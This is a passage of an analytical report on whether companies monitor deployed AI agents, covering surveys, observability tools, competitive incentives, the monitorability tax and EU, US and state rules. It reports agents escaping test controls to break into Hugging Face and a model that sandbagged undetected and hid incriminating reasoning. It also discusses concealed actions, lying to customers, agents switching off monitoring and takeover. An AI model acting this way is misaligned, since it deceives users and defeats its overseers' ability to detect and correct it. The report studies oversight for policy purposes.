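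Cisco's survey suggests that the monitoring can be limited. Although 87% of respondents called monitoring AI a priority, 56% said they couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. About half said their observability tools weren't built to monitor AI, and 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Better software would help with the first two problems, but organisations would still have to decide who has the authority to stop an agent.

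Academic researchers have less to gain from an alarming result, but their samples are small. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those 86 answered the question about how they evaluate their agents. Of the 31, 23 relied on people to check the output, 16 used a language model as a judge and 13 used fixed rules; many used more than one method. With so few answers, the true share relying on people could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than the reported 74%.

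The sample also came largely from Berkeley's AI events and the researchers' professional networks. Amazon, Google and IBM were among the study's donors, and some of the authors work at IBM. But these ties don't give the researchers an observability vendor's direct interest in showing that companies need more observability.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. In some of these teams' systems, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, and an expert reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. This is close to the cascade and random audit that a safety team would want. However, the judge was checking for wrong answers, so it could miss an agent that gave a correct answer while hiding something.

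When the survey also asked builders about their main challenge, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. The interviewed teams generally prioritized quality and correctness over security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to prevent damage. That was reasonable in 2025, when 68% of the deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, but it is less reassuring for agents that take 50 steps on their own.

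Human review also usually comes after the work is done. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their coding agents in real time and instead reviewed the finished code. One said the agent's code sometimes needed stricter review than a colleague's. Careful review can find faults in the code, but it won't necessarily reveal that the agent opened a password file while working.

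### What the products measure

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) lists what commercial observability platforms collect from AI systems: traces, token costs, delays, grades for output quality and, increasingly, usage and feedback from individual users. Li (2026), in *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)*, reports that Splunk's agent monitoring covers performance, quality, cost and security risks. These measurements can expose some misconduct, but each has an obvious gap.

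| Commercial measure | Misconduct it might expose | Misconduct it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and cost | An agent running unapproved copies of itself | A harmful action that uses a normal number of tokens |
| Delays and errors | Repeated failed attempts to open a forbidden file | An unauthorised action that succeeds the first time |
| Answer quality | Deliberately poor work that looks poor | Good-looking code with a hidden weakness |
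| User feedback | Harm that the user notices | Harm to somebody else, or harm that helps the user |
| Data leaks and attacks | Customer records sent to an outside address | Misuse of data that the agent has permission to handle |

Commercial measures can even make a misbehaving agent look successful. For example, one version of the refund agent might falsely tell customers that their refund is on its way. Its sessions would be short and cheap, and customers surveyed right afterwards would be happy. A dashboard that compares cost with satisfaction would rank this version above an honest one, and the company might give it more work. The complaints would arrive weeks later, and somebody would have to connect them to the original sessions.

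Security products come closer to what a safety team needs. Datadog's AI Guard, launched in 2026, protects agents from poisoning attacks and from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. The product is designed to stop hostile outsiders. If an agent exceeded its authority without being attacked, AI Guard might have no malicious text to find.

The research literature shows a similar imbalance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, many of them about older kinds of machine learning. Operational performance (such as delay, errors and cost) and "safety" were among the most commonly monitored properties. The review uses "safety" to mean harmful outputs, attacks and policy violations. "Reasoning and alignment", which covers whether a model's reasoning is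 readable and correct for its goal, was among the least common, and only practitioner sources covered it. These are counts of publications, so they show where attention goes but not how many firms use each method.

#### Whether buyers can tell a good monitor from a bad one

There is also little evidence that the available tools work in real use. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine tested monitoring in live production. Naveed and colleagues found the evidence especially limited for generative AI, where vendors' own claims make up much of it.

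Competition among vendors improves the qualities that customers can judge. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of bad cases and another catches 50%. A customer would need about ten known cases to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If 1% of sessions contain an ordinary mistake, reviewing 1,000 random sessions would provide enough cases. If serious misconduct happens once a year, collecting ten cases would take about ten years, and the customer would need some other way to learn about the cases that both monitors missed. Vendors therefore have more to gain from catching more common mistakes, or from making the dashboard easier to use, than from getting better at catching rare, serious misconduct.

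Planted cases would let customers compare monitors much sooner, but many companies don't have anyone who can write realistic examples of an agent hiding its actions. The company could afford the $1,500-a-day check for misconduct, but without such examples to test it on, it couldn't tell whether the check worked.

### Which parts carry over

Of the monitoring that commercial customers pay for, traces are the most useful to investigators, because an engineer who wants to know why a refund failed needs much the same record as an investigator who suspects the agent of theft. But commercial customers can often manage with a sample that leaves out prompts and outputs, while an investigator needs complete records of the riskiest sessions. A company that has already built the logging can keep those complete records for little extra money if somebody asks for them.

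Commercial demand also helps pay for reliable agent identities. A company that wants to know which agents are worth their cost has to record which agent made each model call. That record could later help an investigator find every session by a suspect agent. But billing can be less precise than an investigation needs. A finance department may be content with one total for all the agents in customer service, and a subagent may appear only as part of its parent's bill.

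Controls that block an action are useful whatever caused it. If the refund agent tries to send card details to an unknown address, a data-leak filter can stop it whether the agent is confused, hijacked or acting deliberately. Shutting down an agent is less automatic. Naveed and colleagues found that existing tools largely automate observing systems, detecting problems and reporting them, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. The 38% of organisations that haven't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent may be able to shut it down but have nobody who feels entitled to do so.

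The specialised parts of a safety programme carry over much less well. These include test cases in which a model tries to avoid detection, reviewers who can recognise such behaviour, and audits of sessions that nothing flagged. A deployer that rents its model can't use probes, however much it spends on observability. One customer's subscription also doesn't pay for comparing the same model's behaviour across fifty companies.

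Commercial demand probably pays for most of the recording and alerting that a safety programme needs, at least in larger companies. The records make dependence on AI safer because investigators can search them when they learn of a problem. Customers seem much less likely to pay for finding misconduct that doesn't affect cost, speed or answer quality.

### Free and shared tools

Free tools fill part of this gap. Once somebody has written a log format or trained a classifier, thousands of companies can use it without making it less useful to each other. Sales can fail to fund such work because each company would rather wait for another to pay. Companies still fund some of it when they need it for their own products or can sell something that works with it.

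OpenTelemetry's shared log formats are an example. They let customers change vendors without rebuilding their logs. APMdigest's *Observability at a Crossroads* reports that in a separate Grafana Labs survey, 77% of respondents said open source or open standards were important to their observability strategy. Grafana Labs builds its business on open-source software, so it has an interest in this result too. Shared formats also let a safety researcher write one monitor for many companies' records, as long as the companies use compatible versions.

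Companies can also get a monitoring model for free. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy it. The model checks content against a policy that the user writes. A travel company could write a policy that forbids its agents from hiding actions or changing permissions, then run the model on its own servers so no customer data leaves the company. If the agents use another developer's model, the monitor is also less likely to have the same faults as the agents.

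OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on Safety Reasoner, a tool it had already built to protect its own products. OpenAI therefore paid for much of the development to meet its own commercial need, and other companies got a version of the result. This is a stronger argument for commercial funding than a vendor's revenue is, because a small company or a charity can use the model without buying anything from OpenAI.

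The published tests, however, cover content moderation, OpenAI's original purpose for the models. OpenAI compared the models on its internal content policies, its 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a set of messages to an open-source chatbot. On the internal test, which required a model to apply several policies correctly at once, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the much larger gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat they did slightly worse. None of these tests measured whether a model could detect an agent exceeding its authority or concealing its actions, so a company that wanted to use the models for this would have to create its own tests.

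The licence for gpt-oss-safeguard is free, but OpenAI warns that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to use on all of a platform's content. A company that adopts it would still have to pay for servers, engineers to put it behind a cheaper first check, and people to review the alerts. In the example deployment, engineers and reviewers already account for $8,400 of the $12,250 daily cost.

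Companies can reduce some of that work by sharing what they learn. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, helped OpenAI test the model and set up a community where users can exchange evaluation results and advice on using open models. If members published how many bad cases each monitor caught, buyers could compare monitors on better evidence than vendors' claims. Members would need to keep some test cases private, because a developer could accidentally include public ones in a new model's training data. An attacker can also download a monitor with open weights and privately rewrite a message until it passes.

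## Whether competition leads firms to cut monitoring

A company that monitors out of self-interest adds more monitoring until the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of its own losses. If other people bear part of the harm, the company stops too early. Suppose the company running the example deployment can buy monitoring in steps of $5,000 a day, each step prevents less harm than the one before, and the company bears a fifth of the harm.

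| Daily spending | Harm prevented by the latest $5,000 | Company's share of that harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $800 |

The company stops at $10,000 because the next step would cost it $5,000 and save it only $3,000. Society as a whole would still gain from that step, since it would prevent $15,000 of harm. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

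This calculation doesn't involve a rival, so a monopoly would stop at the same point. Competition makes the problem worse only if a firm can win business by monitoring less, for example because less monitoring lets it charge lower prices or offer a faster agent.

### Two firms that would both rather monitor

Suppose two firms sell rival customer-service agents, and each makes $100,000 a day before paying for monitoring. Monitoring costs $12,000 a day, close to the estimate for the example deployment. A firm that cuts monitoring while its rival keeps it takes $5,000 a day of profit from the rival. But each firm that cuts monitoring also has more failures, which make customers distrust all such agents and cost each of the two firms $10,000 a day.

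| | Firm B monitors | Firm B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A monitors** | A earns $88,000, B earns $88,000 | A earns $73,000, B earns $95,000 |
| **Firm A cuts** | A earns $95,000, B earns $73,000 | A earns $80,000, B earns $80,000 |

Each firm earns $7,000 more by cutting monitoring, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut it and earn $80,000 each, although each would earn $88,000 if both monitored. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include any harm to the public.

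In general, a firm gains by cutting when:

c + g > h + p

Here c is the cost of monitoring, g is the profit the firm takes from its rival, h is the firm's own loss from the extra failures, and p is the business it loses from customers who object to the cut. In the example, the left side is 12 + 5 and the right side is 10 + 0, in thousands of dollars.

Changing one number can reverse the result. If customers withdraw $10,000 of business a day from a firm that cuts monitoring, cutting leaves the firm $3,000 worse off, and both firms monitor. If customers impose no penalty but monitoring costs $1,000 a day, or 1% of profit, cutting leaves the firm $4,000 worse off, and both firms again monitor.

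Both reversals depend on failures that somebody notices. A firm may expect no loss from a rare kind of deliberate misconduct by its agents, and its customers can't tell whether it checks for it. In that case h and p are both zero, so even a $1,000 monitor loses money. Firms therefore still have a reason to cut cheap monitoring, unless it catches failures that cost them or their customers something.

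### What the theory of safety races adds

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down, and only the first team to finish wins. The risk of disaster can rise with the number of teams and with how much they dislike losing to each other. It also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution it must drop to catch up.

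That model fits a race to build a new system better than the sale of customer-service agents. A travel company can change suppliers next year, so a vendor that loses the sale today could still win the company's business later. The model is more relevant to developers' internal use of agents for AI research, where a delay could make a company lose its lead.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treat safety as a collective action problem and argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do the same and would lose little by being the only careful one. In the two-firm example, a firm that monitors alone is $15,000 a day worse off than if both monitored. If each firm could verify that the other was monitoring, and expected to compete with it for years, both might keep monitoring for fear that cutting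 back would lead the other to do the same.

Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system compared with an unsafe one a "safety tax". Cheaper computing does not always make this tax easier to pay, according to a model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. In that model, cheaper computing made disaster more likely when competitors were evenly matched and performance grew faster with spending than safety did. A company whose monitors become cheaper to run could spend the savings on running more agents.

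### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's 2025 workshops who said that customers have to want monitoring before a supplier builds it, because otherwise they have no incentive to pay for an extra feature. Another participant said that AI makers and deployers face few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. Participants also said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long agent tasks raise particular resource problems.

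The researchers chose the heading "Competitive pressures", a phrase from a paper they cite by Pratt and Tanjaya. None of the participants they quote described dropping a monitor because a rival had done so. The closest remark was about a "move fast and break things" mindset among developers, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. That mindset could come from competition or from company culture.

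The quotations are anonymous and come from near-verbatim notes of workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The pressures that people in the field describe match the theory fairly well, but the quotations can't show how many firms cut monitoring, how much they cut, or whether a firm that blames cost would monitor if the price fell. The workshops also took place in April and May 2025, before large price cuts made checks by small models much cheaper.

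### Contracts that keep no records

Companies' actual choices are better evidence, although competition is rarely the only explanation for them. Under a contract with zero data retention, a developer deletes the customer's text once it has processed each request. It can still check requests as they arrive, but it can't compare them later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one attack this would hide, in which someone rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

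From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required data from its strongest models to be retained for 30 days, even when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A day later, Microsoft was reported to be limiting its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. It pointed out that providers of some recent frontier models had required customers to let them keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the offer with Anthropic's data-logging requirement.

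Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service in which customers store the records themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can return to zero retention. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, the new service followed pushback from customers.

The timing suggests but doesn't prove that a rival forced Anthropic to weaken its monitoring. Reuters reported on 20 August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic had been working on the changes for months and was developing the system with more than 100 customers. Those customers objected on privacy grounds. According to Anthropic, many of them work under rules about who may see legal files, drug-safety reports or nonpublic information. Competition probably gave their objection more weight, because a bank that disliked Anthropic's terms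 could buy from OpenAI.

The change also stopped well short of ending monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default and offers the exemption only for a limited time and for customers' internal business applications. It also says real-time classifiers still check all traffic. However, Anthropic can't look for patterns in text it hasn't kept, so the exemption removes the protection the June rule was meant to add.

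OpenAI had a similar gap. In August it still checked each zero-retention customer's interactions separately, and it planned to start introducing a system that compares related interactions in September. So for at least part of the summer, the contract many customers preferred was the one that allowed less monitoring. Both companies then worked on systems that can compare sessions without showing the text to their own staff. Competition over privacy may have encouraged this work, which could leave regulated customers with better monitoring than they had under the old zero-retention contracts.

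#### Exemptions from abuse monitoring

OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their prompts and replies left out of these logs, through either zero retention or an option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. These customers take responsibility for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

Privacy is again the main explanation. A customer that wants its data stored in a region outside the United States must get approval for one of these arrangements. For newer models, OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional storage and processing. If the exemptions were mainly a way to save money on monitoring and undercut rivals, customers would be more likely to get a discount. OpenAI can also deny a customer the exemption for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

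Even so, a developer that refused all such exemptions would probably lose customers to a competitor that allowed them, because customers want the exemptions for privacy.

### Approval prompts and safety commitments

Users also remove safeguards when they face no competition. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands.

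Convenience is the simplest explanation, since the prompts interrupt work and users approve nearly all of them. Employers may add some pressure by expecting more output. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards turning off permission checks altogether. Commercial pressure improved monitoring in this case, because a less annoying check replaced one that people were already avoiding.

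#### Weaker safeguards in internal tests

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products because they were meant to find out what the models could do. The break-in began around 10 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July.

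Testing is a good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from attacking, but a weaker reason not to run a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning, since the monitor wouldn't change the test result. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that such a monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI doesn't blame competition in its account of the incident, and the lack of monitoring could have come from cost, haste or an oversight.

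After a failure imposed large costs on it, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and put much more computing power into monitoring. The timing of this increased spending fits the economic argument. A company that waits for such a failure before spending more on monitoring may act too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

#### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

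Neither privacy nor usefulness explains this clause. It shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, expects rivals' behaviour to affect how much protection it can maintain, but not that OpenAI has used the clause to cut monitoring. The clause also makes standards across the industry depend partly on the least careful developer, particularly if others adopt similar conditions.

### The monitorability tax

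Monitoring could also get worse without budget cuts if developers build models that are harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, proposed that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a slightly weaker model or one that costs more to run, to keep the model's written reasoning useful to a monitor. The tax could also include slower service if the model has to write out more of its reasoning.

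The tax exists partly because a developer can damage this evidence by training on it. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to hide the plan and still cheat. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning. This could mean giving up some improvements, such as tidier or cheaper reasoning, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the loss.

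#### How large the tax might be

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tried to measure the trade-off. It trained a series of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by up to a factor of a hundred, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared models of similar ability to see how well a monitor could predict properties of their behaviour from their reasoning.

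*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a large model using little reasoning can often do the same work as a smaller model that reasons for longer, but that the smaller model was easier to monitor because it wrote down more of what it was doing. To make monitoring easier in this way, a developer has to use more computing power for the smaller model's reasoning and accept slightly less ability than the larger model would have with the same computing power.

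OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the models didn't fit the general pattern. The company measured ability mainly in mathematics, science and coding, and didn't count the extra time users would wait. The results therefore suggest the tax may be small but don't establish its size for a commercial agent.

Even a modest tax could exceed the cost of the monitor. If readable reasoning added 20% to the example deployment's model bill, it would cost $40,000 a day, more than three times the $12,250 for monitoring. In the two-firm example, a company could gain much more by giving up readable reasoning than by cancelling its monitor, and customers might notice only that its agent had become cheaper.

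Developers may be able to reduce the monitorability tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to be monitorable improved results across several settings, including for models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The paper does not yet establish how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

#### Whether any developer has paid it

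There is no clear public example of a developer choosing a slower, costlier or weaker model to keep its reasoning readable. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that this trade-off might become necessary as models improved. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, although it had found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitor detecting it.

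OpenAI spent more on monitoring when it added checks for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost." This is strong evidence against the claim that competition always leads developers to cut monitoring. But paying for a monitor is different from paying the monitorability tax, and OpenAI still released a model that gives the monitor less information.

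Competition is plausibly part of why OpenAI released Astra despite the loss of monitorability, because a company that held back its best model would risk losing customers. But Astra was also more useful and, in OpenAI's tests, better at staying within its authorised limits. OpenAI might have judged that the better behaviour outweighed the loss of monitorability, and a company with no competitors could have made the same judgement.

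*Transparency Disclosures* argues that developers may hesitate to pay for readable reasoning unless they know their rivals are doing the same. It recommends that all developers publish comparable measurements, which would make it easier to see who is letting standards fall. Publicity has limits, however. OpenAI's disclosure drew considerable scrutiny, but the company released Astra anyway.

The temptation to cut monitoring may also grow. Researchers have built experimental models that do much of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which could make models faster and more capable. No leading developer has confirmed using a design that abandons written reasoning. If one did and gained a large advantage, its rivals would have to choose between following it and selling a weaker product. Developers may also have privately rejected such designs, in which case they would already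 be giving up some performance to preserve monitoring, without outsiders being able to see it.

### Staff cuts in social media moderation

Social media companies have already cut safety staff after building up large operations. Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2024 that X, formerly Twitter, had reduced its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell by 80%. X also took 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts.

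Competition doesn't explain these cuts very well. X had a new owner with different views on moderation and large debts to pay. Advertisers, its main customers, did penalise it, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Other factors contributed to that fall. Even so, X didn't restore its old moderation system. A penalty from customers can therefore fail to change a company's behaviour if its owner is willing to accept the loss.

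Meta's changes had more to do with the quality of its monitoring. In January 2025, it said its systems were removing too much harmless content, so it limited automatic enforcement mainly to severe violations and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes there, along with a small rise in violent content and bullying on Facebook. An AI company could also have a reason to reduce checking if its filters' false positives annoy customers.

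Companies that buy AI agents have a stronger interest in monitoring than most social media users do, because they pay for the service and lose money when an agent makes a mistake. But AI sessions are usually private, so outsiders can't see and count harmful ones the way they can with social media posts. If an AI developer quietly cut the staff who investigate its models' behaviour, customers might not notice for years.

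### When monitoring helps a company compete

Some monitors are now so cheap and unobtrusive that a firm would gain little advantage over its rivals by cutting them. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, add only about 1% to running costs and refuse fewer harmless requests than before. Better monitoring can also be a selling point. In auto mode, fewer interruptions let agents work for longer.

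Demand from large customers gives developers another reason to keep monitoring. The companies that helped Anthropic design its new safeguards already monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. They objected to Anthropic holding their data, but they wanted to know about stolen credentials and cyberattacks. A developer that offered them no monitoring might lose the sale.

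Most enterprises, however, haven't built the cascades that make checks cheap. Costs may also rise for the most capable agents. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as expecting "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its internal agents. A new check for a problem subtler than weapons misuse could cost far more than 1%.

On this evidence, competition does not usually make companies drop monitors that are cheap and protect paying customers. It puts more pressure on safeguards that require customers to give up privacy or developers to give up performance. The pressure on readable reasoning is the most worrying for control, because a developer can restore a cancelled monitor within days but may need to train a new model to make reasoning readable again.

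## Making monitoring a duty through law, audit and insurance

In the two-firm example, each firm earned $7,000 a day more by cutting its monitoring. An expected penalty above that amount, about $2.6 million a year, would remove the incentive to cut. Both firms would then monitor, and each would earn $8,000 a day more than if both had cut. A legal duty to monitor can therefore help even the companies it binds, provided the penalty is large and likely enough.

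### What the EU AI Act requires

The main monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act calls a company that supplies a system under its own name a provider, and a company that uses one in its work a deployer. A company that builds an agent on a rented model for its own use can be both.

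| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Keep the automatic logs | At least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer staffs it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system | While in use |
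| Deployer monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions; if the system presents a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities | While in use |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs for its users | The system's lifetime |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Usually within 15 days, sooner for deaths |

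The logging rule is loose about what logs must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support the monitoring duties. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to work out for itself whether to log prompts, tool calls or approvals.

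The retention duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a deployer need not keep records that only its supplier holds. Data protection law can change the six-month minimum. Storing six months of deduplicated records would cost the example deployment about $80 a day at the storage prices assumed earlier, which is too little to justify not keeping them.

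Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. If the Act covered the two firms' agents and each firm had turnover of €300 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million. Treating a euro as a dollar, cutting monitoring would still save each firm money unless it expected roughly a one-in-six chance of the maximum fine every year. Few regulators inspect that often or fine that heavily.

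#### The new start dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the final text that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

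The rules on post-market monitoring are in a separate chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. They will have little practical effect before the new dates, because the monitoring checks compliance with requirements that have not started. The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission's *Article 72* now provides for guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, and the Council describes the template as voluntary. Providers of hiring or credit systems will have three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

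Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to release before then. A provider may also argue that swapping in a new model is a minor update, although replacing the model can change an agent's behaviour more than replacing any other part of the system.

#### What the high-risk rules leave out

Wide permissions alone do not make an agent high-risk. The travel company's refund agent would probably fall outside the rules, and so would a coding agent with access to an AI developer's own servers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces another exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Yet several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 began in developers'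 internal tests.

An event counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. If an agent switched off its own monitoring and somebody caught it before it did anything else, the provider might not have to report it.

Separate rules for general-purpose models address the problem more directly. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and asks for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that the code also requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible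 for assurance that risk management is adequate. The paper lists logging and monitoring among the controls that a company's internal auditors could check. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches of the rules.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' models for many businesses, did not sign.

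*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

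The companies later agreed that each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are voluntary and no date requires the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

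The accord is better suited to addressing loss of control than the EU's high-risk rules are, because it covers training and explicitly mentions alignment. But it creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that fell behind would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, and the earlier example of X suggests that some owners will accept both.

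### California and New York

State laws provide some of the missing legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The plan must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

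California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the laws discussed here, California's comes closest to requiring a report of an early attempt at takeover.

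New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was amended to be more like California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both laws remain vulnerable to federal action. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies should check the current status of either law before relying on it.

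Neither law specifies how much traffic a developer must monitor or what share of bad cases it must catch, and the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors more closely therefore finds more to report and attracts more scrutiny than one with poor monitoring, which can truthfully report nothing. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for coverage and recall alongside incident counts, and treating a developer with no reports and low coverage as a concern.

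### Making the firm pay for harm

Liability gives a company a reason to monitor but does not specify how. In the earlier example, a company that bore a fifth of the harm bought only $10,000 of monitoring a day. If courts made it bear more than a third, it would also buy the next $5,000 step, which prevents $15,000 of harm. It would still not buy the step after that, which prevents only $4,000 of harm.

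Courts have already applied ordinary liability rules to chatbots. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Moffatt had a screenshot, so nobody could dispute what the chatbot had written. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The award was only about C$800, but an airline facing thousands of such claims would have good reason to check its chatbot's answers.

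#### Harm larger than the firm

Liability is much weaker when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a startup with $50 million in assets runs an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the startup can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year.

A monitor that halved the risk for $200,000 a year would be worth buying for society, since it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But it would save the startup only $25,000, so the startup would lose money by buying it. Higher damages wouldn't change this, because the startup already stands to lose everything. A large developer has more to lose, but a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt it would create the same problem, and after a successful AI takeover there might be no court able to award damages.

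#### Harm that nobody can trace

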